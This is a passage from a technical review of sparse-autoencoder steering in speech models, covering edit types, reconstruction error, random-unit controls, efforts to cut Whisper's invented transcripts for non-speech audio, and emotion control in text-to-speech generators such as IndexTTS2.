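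Multiplying has no effect on a unit that is off, because any multiple of zero is zero. In the later Whisper study, Aparin and colleagues give this as the reason adding reduced invented transcripts more than multiplying did when they edited only a few units. Multiplying has an advantage for exaggerating or softening something already present, because the edit follows the unit's own timing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses multiplying for this reason, to steer behaviour without completely overwriting it.

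Overwriting sets a unit to a chosen value, regardless of its current strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this to one unit in text models. Wang and colleagues overwrite a selected unit only when it is already active, writing +α to units in the target group and −α to units in the source group. Like multiplying, this cannot switch on an inactive unit. Setting α = 0 changes every active selected unit to zero, so it is not equivalent to making no edit.

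Turning a unit down can make its strength negative. The decoder then subtracts the unit's direction, which never happens while training an SAE with a ReLU. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which studies text models, prevents this by replacing negative strengths with zero. Negative edits can still be effective. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), reversing the direction that amplified a concept suppressed the concept better than using a separate set of units chosen from prompts that lacked it.

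### What happens to the reconstruction error

The SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from the true activation x by an error, e = x − x̂. After changing the code from z to z′, a researcher can put the result back into the model in two ways:

decoding: x′ = D z′ + b = x̂ + D(z′ − z)

direct addition: x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

The columns of D are the units' directions, and b is the decoder's fixed vector. Both methods make the same intended change, D(z′ − z), but decoding also discards e. *The Anatomy of Alignment* decodes the edited code and then adds e back, which gives the same result as direct addition.

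For example, suppose three units have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. If the code is (2, 0, 1), the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The true activation is (2.7, 0.7), so the error is (0.1, −0.1).

| Edit | New code | Decoding | Direct addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 0.7) |
| Add 3 to unit 2 | (2, 3, 1) | (2.6, 3.8) | (2.7, 3.7) |
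| Multiply unit 2 by 3 | (2, 0, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 0.7) |
| Multiply unit 3 by 3 | (2, 0, 3) | (3.8, 2.4) | (3.9, 2.3) |
| Overwrite unit 1 with 3 | (3, 0, 1) | (3.6, 0.8) | (3.7, 0.7) |
| Subtract 3 from unit 3 | (2, 0, −2) | (0.8, −1.6) | (0.9, −1.7) |

Adding 3 to unit 2 moves the activation a long way, but multiplying unit 2 changes nothing because it is off. Even with no edit, decoding moves the activation from (2.7, 0.7) to (2.6, 0.8). The units' directions also overlap. Turning up unit 3 moves the activation mostly along unit 2's direction, so editing one unit can have some of the effect of editing another.

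In a real model, the SAE's reconstruction error can matter a great deal. Koriagin and colleagues decode the edited code at a layer where the SAE misses 18% of the variance. In the AudioSAE study, inserting the SAE into the small Whisper without steering raised WER on clear English speech only from 5.1% to 5.2%. The increase was larger when Aparin and colleagues later inserted SAEs into the large Whisper. Averaged over the layers they tested, WER rose from 2.11% to 6.55%, and the character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 9.29% to 19.09%. They attribute the higher error rate in Chinese to the lack of Chinese speech in the SAE's training data.

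Inserting the SAE without changing any units also reduced the share of non-speech recordings that the large Whisper treated as speech, from 86.88% to 78.73%. An edit that uses decoding therefore needs two baselines, the original model and the model with the SAE inserted but its code unchanged. Comparing the edited output only with the original model would attribute some of the effect of the reconstruction error to the selected units.

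*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* avoids the problem by adding the directions of its two selected units straight to the activation. Direct addition seems the better default, but when the aim is to remove a property, the error it keeps may contain traces of that property that no unit captures.

### The averaged direction

Researchers can also steer without a dictionary, using the difference between average activations on examples with and without the property:

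v = mean(x, with the property) − mean(x, without it)

x′ = x + αv

Researchers usually compare learned units with this averaged direction because it takes little compute and needs no SAE. If the direction controls laughter as well as the selected units do, the SAE has not improved control, though it may still help explain how the model produces laughter.

The two methods are closely related. Because the decoder is linear, an averaged direction is exactly equal to

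v = Σ [mean strength of unit j with the property − mean strength without it] × d(j) + (difference in mean error)

where d(j) is the direction of unit j. It therefore includes every unit whose average strength differs between the two sets, including units that differ for irrelevant reasons. Selecting six units keeps six terms of this sum and, in most studies, gives them equal weight or weights them by their usual strength. This should reduce off-target change if the selection is good, but it also discards real parts of the property that the other units and the error carry.

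The choice of examples matters as much here as it does for selecting units. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, made slow and fast versions of the same recordings with software that preserves pitch, so the words and the speaker cancel out in the subtraction. They also clamp the averaged direction:

x′ = x + (t − p) v̂

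Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, p is the activation's position along v̂, measured from neutral speech, and t is the target position. The correction shrinks to zero as the activation reaches the target, which matters when repeated additions build up over a long sentence.

### Why steering strengths are not comparable

The number that a paper reports as its steering strength has no common unit:

| Study | What a strength of 1 means | Main values used |
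|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues, AudioSAE | Adding or subtracting 1 at each selected unit | 1 and 3 |
| Aparin and colleagues, later Whisper study | Adding or subtracting each unit's average strength | 3 and 5 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | A step of length 1 along each unit's direction | −60 to 60 |
| Koriagin and colleagues | One "activation scale" for each unit | −50 to 60 |
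| Wang and colleagues | Overwriting active units with 1 or −1 | 0 to 20 |
| *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* | One standard deviation of each unit's nonzero strengths | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Verdini and colleagues | Half the distance between slow and fast speech | −3 to 3 |

The same strength value can describe very different edits. The two Whisper studies used the same dictionary for the last encoder layer of the small Whisper, and both tried a strength of 3. The AudioSAE study added or subtracted 3 at 100 units, which raised WER on clear English speech to 98.4% and made the transcripts useless. The later study moved 25 units by three times their average strength, and WER was 4.45%.

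A strength of 60 is just as hard to interpret. In the IndexTTS2 study, it moves the activation a distance of 60 for each selected unit, or about 147 for six units whose directions are at right angles. Koriagin and colleagues multiply 60 by a number they describe only as one of the "feature-wise activation scales". If that number is an average over all tokens, including those where the unit is off, the edit adds only about a fifth of the unit's average value when active, because with 50 of 16,384 units active at a time, a typical unit is on for about 0.3% of tokens. If the average covers only tokens where the unit is active, the edit adds 60 times that value.

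The same step can have different effects, because a step of length 60 is large if activations at that layer have a length of 100 but small if they have a length of 5,000. Edits would be easier to compare if their size were given as the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation, together with the number of units, layers and time steps edited.

### Random units as a control

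A large enough change in almost any direction will alter the speech, and a classifier may respond to the damage. To show that the selected units matter, researchers need to apply the same edit to units chosen at random.

The IndexTTS2 study shows why selected units should be compared with random ones. For anger, the six selected units scored 0.912 on an automatic measure of similarity to real angry speech, and six random units scored 0.892. Without the random control, 0.912 would look like strong evidence for the selection rule. The random units even scored higher than units chosen by activation size (0.822) or by counting speech tokens (0.825), so a plausible selection rule can do worse than random selection. The gap was much clearer in listener ratings. Across emotions, 20 raters gave the selected units 3.22 out of 5 for emotional accuracy and the random units 1.82, so the small gap for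 anger seems to come at least partly from the automatic measure.

The random edit used as a control must also be as large as the real edit. Wang and colleagues found that editing 30 random units in the codec Mimi changed perceived gender, age and accent less than editing their selected units did. But their edit affects a unit only when it is already active, and the score they used to select units favours those that are active often. Random units would usually be active less often, so the control probably changed fewer time steps. A fairer control would use random units that are active about as often as the selected ones.

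*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* ranks units by how much their average strength differs between recordings with and without a property. To test the rule itself with a stricter control, the researchers applied it to thousands of random directions in the speech generator Qwen3-TTS and steered with the best two for each property. This barely moved the speech towards the target, even though the random directions predicted many of the properties well.

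Koriagin and colleagues compared their edited speech with unedited speech but not with randomly edited speech. General damage from editing is unlikely to explain their gender result, because raising and lowering the gender unit moved perceived gender in opposite directions. For the laughter unit, they report only the effect of increasing it, so a random control would be especially useful there.

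## Editing a speech recogniser to stop invented transcripts

Whisper often produces fluent sentences from recordings with no speech. Researchers call this hallucination, and reducing it has become the main practical test of editing a speech recogniser. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 model on 301,317 files of noise, sound effects and silence, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of the invented transcripts were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching".

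Whisper also invents text when it transcribes real speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites work by Koenecke and colleagues on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they involved violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses.

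### Why Whisper writes text for noise

According to Zolkepli, audio without speech does little to narrow the decoder's choice of the next token, so the decoder produces text that was common in its training data. The invented transcripts support this explanation, since phrases such as "thanks for watching" and "subtitles by the Amara.org community" are typical of video captions, a major source of Whisper's training text.

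When Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to use its no-speech marker, they included only a sample of the segments without speech. Aparin and colleagues suggest that other stretches of noise, music or silence were paired with unrelated text in the training data, which would teach the model to connect the two.

The length of a recording also affects how often invented text appears. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths, the recogniser produced words for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

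Whisper seems to hold information that could prevent the error. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on the decoder of large-v3 to separate 400 recordings of speech from 400 without speech. They focused on non-speech recordings that Whisper had turned into coherent words. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes made no mistakes. However, the probes used the activation at the last token, when the transcript was complete, so they may have detected typical invented phrases rather than the absence of speech. The two groups of recordings also came from different datasets, which makes them easier to tell apart.

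### Whisper's own filter

Whisper's software already tries to discard invented text. For each segment, it computes two numbers:

- p, the probability that the decoder gives to the no-speech marker
- l, the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript, which measures the decoder's confidence in the text

By default, the software discards the text only if p is above 0.6 and l is below −1.0. An l of −1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token. Suppose the sound of an engine gives p = 0.9 and the text "thank you" with l = −0.3, or about 74% per token. The software keeps the text because the decoder gave the words a high probability, even though the no-speech marker was also very likely.

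Aparin and colleagues report that invented text often has both high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it passes the filter on either measure. Some software, such as vLLM, a program for running models in production, leaves out both thresholds, according to Zolkepli.

### The first edit with SAE units

In the AudioSAE study, Aparin and colleagues tried to make the small Whisper model better at recognising when a recording contains no speech. They counted a non-speech recording as a false detection if p was below 0.5, and ignored l. Adding or subtracting 1 at each of 100 units cut the average false detection rate across three datasets from 0.37 to 0.11, but raised WER on clear English speech from 5.1% to 5.5%.

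At triple strength, the edit almost eliminated false detections but raised WER to 98.4%. An edit can score perfectly on noise by damaging the encoder's output so badly that the decoder no longer detects speech in anything, so the false-detection rate is informative only alongside a test on real speech.

Some of the improvement at normal strength came from inserting the SAE, before any edit. This lowered the rate on WHAM!, a collection of background noise, from 0.51 to 0.36, and the average across the three datasets from 0.37 to 0.30. Changing the units then lowered the average to 0.11, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total drop.

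The damage depended on which units Aparin and colleagues chose. The 100 units behind the 98.4% result came from a classifier trained on FSD50K, a collection of sound effects. When they chose 100 units using the noise collection MUSAN instead, triple strength still cut false detections to between 1% and 4%, and WER was 13.9%, which is poor for clear speech but far from a collapse.

They also tested an averaged direction, which cut the average rate to 0.22 with a WER of 5.3%. Ten SAE units at triple strength gave a slightly lower rate of 0.19, with a WER of 5.4%. The 100 units at normal strength halved the averaged direction's rate and raised WER by 0.2 points, but it is unclear whether a stronger push along the averaged direction would have done the same. The location of the edit is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as the last encoder layer and the appendix as layer 8.

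### The follow-up on two models

In June 2026, Aparin and colleagues published a larger test that used both parts of Whisper's filter. They counted a non-speech recording as a hallucination if the filter would let its text through, which happens when p is below 0.6 or l is above −1.0. They chose the units and tuned the edits on 61,896 recordings, then tested them on 26,963 others. The test set combined WHAM! and FSD50K with UrbanSound8K, a collection of short city sounds that they had not used for tuning.

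Some FSD50K clips contain voices, so a correct transcript could count as a hallucination. This probably matters little, because leaving out clips with labels for speech, music or human sounds lowered the small model's baseline on that dataset only from 81.9% to 80.8%.

The researchers first trained a classifier at each encoder layer to predict which recordings would get past the filter. Averaged over layers, classifiers that used SAE units had an AUROC of 0.74 for the small model and 0.80 for large-v3. Those that used the original activations had 0.76 and 0.77, so the SAE did not make hallucinations much easier to predict. Accuracy was highest in the last layers, and 50 to 100 units were enough to get almost the same accuracy as the full set.

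The useful units also depended on the type of noise. For the small model, a classifier trained only on MUSAN scored 0.49 on WHAM!, which is no better than guessing. Aparin and colleagues therefore used all their training datasets combined to choose which units to edit.

Multiplying the units' strengths preserved the small model's WER better than adding to them when the researchers edited many units, but they chose adding, which works better with few units. They edited 25 units at three times their average strength in the small model and 10 units at five times their average strength in large-v3, both at the last encoder layer. They also tried editing 10 units at each of two layers in large-v3, at 3.5 times their average strength.

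| Model and edit | Hallucination rate | WER, clear English | Character error rate, Chinese (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no edit | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small, averaged direction, last layer | 65.55% | 3.53% | 32.25% |
| Small, 25 units, last layer | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, no edit | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, averaged direction, last layer | 82.37% | 4.11% | 5.62% |
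| Large-v3, 10 units, last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |
| Large-v3, 10 units at each of layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

The small model improved most. Its rate of invented transcripts on UrbanSound8K fell from 67.09% to 8.68%, so the edit also worked on a dataset that wasn't used to choose it. FSD50K was harder, and 26.12% of its recordings still got past the filter.

For large-v3, editing two layers gave the lowest rate of invented transcripts, but editing only the last layer seems the better choice. Its rate was just 1.7 points higher, it raised WER much less, and it did better on WHAM! and FSD50K. The second edited layer helped only on UrbanSound8K, where it lowered the rate from 30.68% to 19.88%.

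Editing the SAE units worked far better than applying the averaged direction in both models. Applying the averaged direction at three layers of the small model brought its rate down to 40.60%, but WER rose to 4.98%, so the SAE edit was better on both measures. This comparison is stronger evidence for the units than the AudioSAE result. But neither study tried the same edit with randomly chosen units, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on which units are chosen.

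### What the edits cost

The edits reduced accuracy most in Chinese. Editing the small model raised its character error rate from 21.96% to 79.01% on FLEURS, a multilingual set of read sentences, and from 26.98% to 92.98% on AISHELL-1, a larger Mandarin dataset. Transcripts with that many errors are close to useless. Even the milder single-layer edit to large-v3 more than quadrupled its error rate on FLEURS.

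The SAEs' lack of Chinese training data probably explains only part of this. Inserting unedited SAEs into the small model, one layer at a time, raised the FLEURS error rate to an average of 30.43%. The jump to 79.01% suggests that the edit itself caused most of the added errors, although an average over layers doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer's SAE. Editing layer 11 instead gave a Chinese error rate of 33.57%, but reduced hallucinations only to 38.07%.

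Accuracy fell less on English, but the SAE edit that Aparin and colleagues recommend still worsened the small model's WER on all three English datasets, for example from 9.60% to 12.38% on FLEURS. They nevertheless write that steering consistently improved the small model's English WER.

The same edit had its most extreme effect in the small model's first layer, where it cut the hallucination rate to 0.89% but raised WER on clear English to 124%, meaning the model made more errors than there were words. As in the AudioSAE study, the model scored almost perfectly on noise but could no longer transcribe speech. Aparin and colleagues had tuned the edit's strength for the last layer, so a weaker edit might have done less harm.

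Inserting SAEs without editing any units left the small model's average hallucination rate almost unchanged at 72.61%, so the edit probably caused the reduction in that model. Unedited SAEs did lower the rate in large-v3, so part of the reduction there could come from reconstruction error.

### Switching off or retraining attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the cause in the decoder's self-attention heads instead. These are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the large-v3 decoder has 20 numbered heads per layer. The unedited model produced some text for 99.97% of UrbanSound8K recordings. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced this to 24.10%, but raised WER on clear English from 2.12% to 3.57%.

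The heads do not contribute independently. Switching off head 0 as well raised the hallucination rate from 24.10% to 28.91% and WER to 15.87%. Wang and colleagues chose the heads using the same recordings they tested on, so the hallucination rate may be higher than 24.10% on other kinds of noise.

They then retrained only the heads with these three numbers in every decoder layer, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.51% of the recordings, with a WER of 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way cut the rate to 0.01% but raised WER to 100%, because the model stopped transcribing speech.

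The number of invented transcripts longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Length matters here because more than half of the original model's transcripts for these recordings were just the word "so", which a simple hallucination rate counts the same as an invented sentence.

Aparin and colleagues compare their edits with these results and conclude that SAE steering approaches the performance of fine-tuning. On UrbanSound8K, their two-layer edit has a rate of 19.88%, between the figures for switching off heads and for Calm-Whisper. But the comparison cannot show which method removes more invented text, because Wang and colleagues counted recordings that produced text, while Aparin and colleagues counted recordings whose confidence values would pass Whisper's filter.

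### What the hallucination rate measures

The choice of measure has a large effect even before any edit. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, count text that remains after a filter has discarded every segment with p above 0.6. Their filter does not appear to use l. On UrbanSound8K, the unedited models have very different rates in the three studies:

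| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Small | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Calm-Whisper* | Any text | Not tested | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues, follow-up | p below 0.6 or l above −1.0 | 67.09% | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after the filter on p | 12.33% | 76.08% |

The gap between 67.09% and 12.33% for the small model probably comes from text that the model invents with high confidence. For example, if a recording has p = 0.9 and the model transcribes it as "thank you" with high confidence, it counts as a hallucination under the rule that includes l but not under the filter that uses p alone.

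With Whisper's default filter on, a recording that no longer passes produces no transcript, so the fall in the follow-up's rate from 72.63% to 14.11% should mean that users see much less invented text from noise. The decoder may still generate that text, however. The edit may only have made the no-speech marker more likely and the words less likely, in which case the text would return in software without the filter.

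The AudioSAE figure of 0.11 is even weaker evidence, because it ignores l. It counts a recording with a high no-speech probability as a success, even if the model is confident enough in its text that the default filter would keep it. Aparin and colleagues also note that the no-speech probability of real speech barely changed after steering, so they relied on WER to detect damage. This is a further sign that p can look normal when the transcript is wrong.

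Both SAE studies also contain a circularity, because Aparin and colleagues used the confidence values to label the recordings, choose the units and score the results. In the follow-up, they also tuned the strength of the edit to reduce the same rate they used to score the results. Testing on separate recordings guards against overfitting to particular sounds, but not against an edit that changes the confidence values more than the text.

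### Tests that count the text

No one appears to have repeated either SAE experiment and counted the transcripts. The closest test is by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, who edited the decoder without an SAE. They took decoder activations from non-speech clips that produced text, subtracted activations from clips that correctly produced none, and found the few directions that best captured the differences. The edit then removes these directions from each activation:

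h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the activation, each row of B is a direction of length 1, and α = 1 removes the directions completely. For large-v3, the edit used four directions at decoder layer 28. To protect real speech, it was applied only when Whisper's first attempt gave p of at least 0.05.

The share of UrbanSound8K recordings that still had text after the filter fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. The directions were estimated from another dataset, so the effect did not depend on fitting them to these sounds. Word error rate on clear English rose from 4.06% to 6.17%, and the filter discarded 2.86% of the speech recordings. Applying the edit to every recording cut the hallucination rate to 0.87%, but the filter then discarded 10.50% of the speech.

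This shows that an internal edit can remove invented text from Whisper's final output, but mainly by raising the no-speech probability so that the filter deletes the text. The decoder may still write something for every recording, and the edit would be much less useful without the filter.

A separate speech detector is a strong alternative. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tested WhisperX, which removes stretches without speech before Whisper transcribes the rest. Averaged over three datasets, WhisperX produced invented text for 5.24% of recordings, against 4.09% for their edit. Its WER on clear English was only 2.67%, and it discarded no speech recordings. For most users, the more accurate transcripts would outweigh the slightly higher hallucination rate.

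Speech detectors also help when a recording contains both speech and noise, which is closer to ordinary use. Barański and colleagues added noise before or after spoken sentences. A detector called Silero reduced WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. Also deleting repeated text and common invented phrases from the transcripts reduced it to 6.5%. Neither SAE study tested such recordings, so it is unknown whether steering would remove text from the pauses without losing the speech around them. Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the recordings in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds.

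Zolkepli counted the transcripts directly, without Whisper's filter. Large-v3 produced some output for all 1,810 non-speech clips, although sometimes only a full stop. It produced words for 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words for only 9.3% of the other sounds.

That version had also become worse at transcribing speech. Zolkepli tested it on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". It recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, so it had partly learned to suppress text whether or not anyone was speaking.

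Training on both non-speech audio and spoken versions of these phrases worked better. Zolkepli's best model reduced the rate of words on silence from 61.9% to 2.4% and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The same test would be useful for SAE edits, because an edited Whisper could have a low WER on audiobooks and still fail to transcribe "thank you" when someone says it.

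## Editing a speech generator: emotion, laughter, voice and tempo

Edited speech generators are harder to judge than edited recognisers, which researchers can check against a correct transcript. An edit to a generator should change one property of the speech, such as anger, and leave the words and the voice unchanged. Two studies from 2026 tried this with SAE units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes adding and removing emotions in the generator IndexTTS2. Koriagin and colleagues changed laughter, perceived gender and tempo in CosyVoice 3. The IndexTTS2 study includes controls and listener ratings, and its units barely outperform an averaged direction. The effects in CosyVoice 3 look much larger, but Koriagin and colleagues published no measurements of what else changed.

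### How the emotion edits work

IndexTTS2 takes the voice and the emotional style from separate recordings, which let the researchers change the emotion while keeping the text and voice the same. Its backbone predicts speech tokens, and a flow-matching model and a vocoder turn the backbone's output into sound.

The researchers had IndexTTS2 read 400 English texts in 20 voices and seven styles (neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), which gave 56,000 utterances. Each time the model generated a speech token, they recorded the activation at layer 16 of the backbone, a vector of 1,280 numbers. They trained a TopK dictionary of 4,096 units on these activations, with 32 units active per token. Six-sevenths of the training speech was emotional, a much larger share than in ordinary recordings, which probably made emotion units easier to find.

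A larger dictionary, with 10,240 units, reconstructed the activations more accurately but spread each emotion across more units, so the researchers used the smaller one. That choice partly explains why so few units are needed to control an emotion.

For each of three emotions (anger, happiness and sadness), the researchers selected the six units that were active in the largest number of emotional sentences compared with neutral readings of the same text. The three sets had no units in common. To add an emotion, the researchers started with a neutral style recording and raised that emotion's six units by the same amount at every generated speech token. To remove an emotion, they started with an emotional style recording and lowered its six units.

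### What a single unit changes

Raising one emotion-related unit made the speech higher and slightly louder:

| Measure | Unedited | Edited | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | 168.0 Hz | 191.1 Hz | 0.0001 |
| Loudness (RMS energy) | 0.0271 | 0.0315 | 0.008 |
| Duration | 1.69 s | 1.66 s | 0.69 |

The 23 Hz increase is a little over two semitones, which most listeners would notice. The speech became only about 1.3 decibels louder, and its duration did not clearly change.

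The IndexTTS2 study does not give the number of utterances in this test. Mean pitch had a standard deviation of only 11 Hz across the unedited utterances. Pitch would normally vary much more across a mix of men's and women's voices, so the test probably covered one voice or a few similar ones.

In another test, the researchers edited the unit in 20 neutral utterances, at strengths from −60 to 60, and measured the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a sound weighted by its energy. Positive strengths raised the centroid, which makes speech sound brighter, and negative ones generally lowered it. But excited speech of any kind is typically higher-pitched, louder and brighter, so these measurements alone cannot distinguish anger from happiness.

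The number of units needed also depended on the emotion. Editing one unit was enough to steadily raise an automatic happiness score, but editing three or six worked better for anger and sadness.

### Results with six units

The automatic score comes from emotion2vec, a model that turns a clip into an embedding intended to capture its emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the embeddings of real recordings from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. An edited clip's emotion score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that average. When the aim was to remove an emotion, they compared the clip with neutral speech instead.

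They tested 100 combinations of text and voice per emotion. Each cell below gives the emotion score, the WER and the speaker similarity, in that order:

| Edit | Six selected units | Averaged direction | Six random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding anger | 0.912 / 0.3% / 0.569 | 0.910 / 0.1% / 0.552 | 0.892 / 1.4% / 0.628 |
| Adding happiness | 0.885 / 2.2% / 0.515 | 0.879 / 4.0% / 0.495 | 0.813 / 6.0% / 0.461 |
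| Adding sadness | 0.880 / 1.5% / 0.481 | 0.876 / 1.9% / 0.516 | 0.858 / 1.7% / 0.637 |
| Removing anger | 0.939 / 2.8% / 0.374 | 0.915 / 2.6% / 0.392 | 0.841 / 0.8% / 0.342 |
| Removing happiness | 0.924 / 2.3% / 0.301 | 0.920 / 1.5% / 0.379 | 0.886 / 2.1% / 0.343 |
| Removing sadness | 0.941 / 0.8% / 0.441 | 0.933 / 1.6% / 0.436 | 0.939 / 0.8% / 0.427 |

The selected units had a higher emotion score than the averaged direction in all six comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.006 for adding an emotion and 0.004 to 0.024 for removing one. These results have no error bars, so the smaller margins could easily be due to chance.

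Neither method did consistently better on the other two measures. The selected units had the lower WER in three of the six comparisons and the higher speaker similarity in three. Some of the WER differences are tiny. If the 100 cases used the short sentences listed in the study's appendix, such as "The package was delivered this morning", then 0.2 percentage points is about one word.

Random units often scored nearly as high on emotion as the selected units. For removing sadness, they scored 0.939, versus 0.941 for the selected units. The gaps were larger for adding happiness (0.813 versus 0.885) and removing anger (0.841 versus 0.939).

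Editing random units also kept the speech closer to the original voice than editing the selected units when the goal was to add anger or sadness. For sadness, speaker similarity was 0.637 with random units and 0.481 with the selected ones. The random edit may simply have changed the speech less. Emotion itself can also lower speaker similarity, and the researchers did not ask listeners whether the voice sounded like a different person.

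### Missing comparisons

The main results do not include unedited IndexTTS2, so readers cannot tell whether the random units moved the speech towards anger or whether neutral speech already scored about 0.89. A separate test suggests that the score has a narrow range. When the researchers varied the strength from −60 to 60, similarity to the target emotion rose only from about 0.77 to 0.86.

The results also leave out IndexTTS2's own emotional speech. The model accepts emotional recordings and written descriptions of a style, which most users would try first. The study shows that editing units can change emotion, but not that it works better than asking IndexTTS2 for an angry voice.

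The researchers compared their edits with four other generators (VALL-E-X, Spark-TTS, EmoVoice and the first CosyVoice). Editing the selected units scored higher than all four for anger and happiness, while Spark-TTS scored highest for sadness, at 0.907. But editing six random units in IndexTTS2 also scored higher than all four for anger and happiness, so much of the advantage must come from IndexTTS2 itself, or from how its speech is scored, rather than from the choice of units.

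### Why the emotion score is weak evidence

Scores from emotion2vec often disagree with human judgements. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.98 for random pairs of recordings. The scores in the IndexTTS2 study are mostly lower, perhaps because the researchers compared clips with an average or used a different version of the model. Still, a high score is weak evidence of similar emotion, because unrelated recordings can score just as high.

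Tsai and colleagues then corrected for this by subtracting the average embedding, and tested whether the score could pick out the clip with the same emotion as a reference. When all the clips had the same speaker and words, the original emotion2vec chose correctly 49.8% of the time on one dataset and 63.1% on another. Guessing would give 50% on both. When only the wrong clip shared the reference's words, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 3.4%, so the score depended much more on the words than on the emotion.

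Five people also judged which of two synthetic clips better matched the emotion of a reference. On 400 comparisons where they strongly agreed, versions of emotion2vec fine-tuned on emotion labels matched the human choice 52% to 65% of the time.

*Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result with speech from newer generators, including IndexTTS2 and CosyVoice 3. The emotion2vec score matched listeners' choices in 65.5% of 635 comparisons, and its correlation with the strength of their preferences was only 0.31. A model trained directly on listeners' comparisons matched their choices 75% of the time.

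These tests compare individual clips, whereas the IndexTTS2 study compares each clip with an average of many recordings. Averaging should reduce the influence of any one speaker or sentence, but it would not remove properties that the recordings share, such as the sound of IEMOCAP's microphones and rooms. The researchers also took the reference recordings for IndexTTS2 from IEMOCAP, so some edits may have raised the score by making the speech sound more like IEMOCAP's recordings.

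### What listeners heard

Twenty people rated the edited speech on a scale from 0 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each clip:

| Edit | Emotional accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected units | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Averaged direction | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random units | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The large gap in emotional accuracy between the selected and random units remains the best evidence that the choice of units matters. Speech edited with random units also received the lowest naturalness rating, so a greater loss of naturalness does not explain the selected units' effect.

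Steering with the SAE scored only 0.12 points higher than steering with the averaged direction for emotional accuracy, and 0.11 higher for naturalness. The study doesn't report margins of error or the number of clips, and with 20 raters, differences this small could be due to chance. These results give little reason to train an SAE just to make a voice angrier.

The ratings are also averages over emotions, so they do not show whether, for example, anger worked better than sadness. The score of 3.22 is hard to judge without ratings for unedited speech or for IndexTTS2's own emotional speech.

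### Stronger edits and a second generator

The selected units most clearly outperformed the averaged direction at a high steering strength, with a WER of 0.57% versus 2.86%. The averaged direction dropped 2.05% of the words on average and 14.89% in the worst case, while the selected units dropped none.

This could make units useful for strong emotional effects, but the study does not report emotion scores for this test. The selected units may have preserved the words because they changed the speech less. The study also does not give the strength used or show that the two edits moved the activations by the same distance. A fair test would adjust both edits until listeners heard the same amount of emotion, then compare how well each preserved the words.

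In another test, the researchers raised the target emotion's units while lowering units linked to neutral speech or an opposing emotion. This increased pitch more than raising the target units alone did. They measured only pitch, so it is unclear whether the combined edit sounded more emotional.

They also tried the method on LLaSA, a generator with a single transformer and a codec with one codebook. As they increased the strength of six anger units, the emotion score rose above that of neutral speech and moved towards that of real anger. This suggests that the method is not specific to IndexTTS2. However, they tested only one emotion and did not test random units, measure WER or collect listener ratings. The IndexTTS2 results show that the emotion score means little without those checks.

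### What emotion edits can cost

Strengthening an edit to a model's own neurons can badly affect the words it speaks. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repeat neutral recordings with a given emotion. For each emotion, they selected 0.5% of the neurons they examined, choosing from those that were active more often in successful attempts at that emotion than at any other. They then multiplied the activity of these neurons during generation, without training an SAE.

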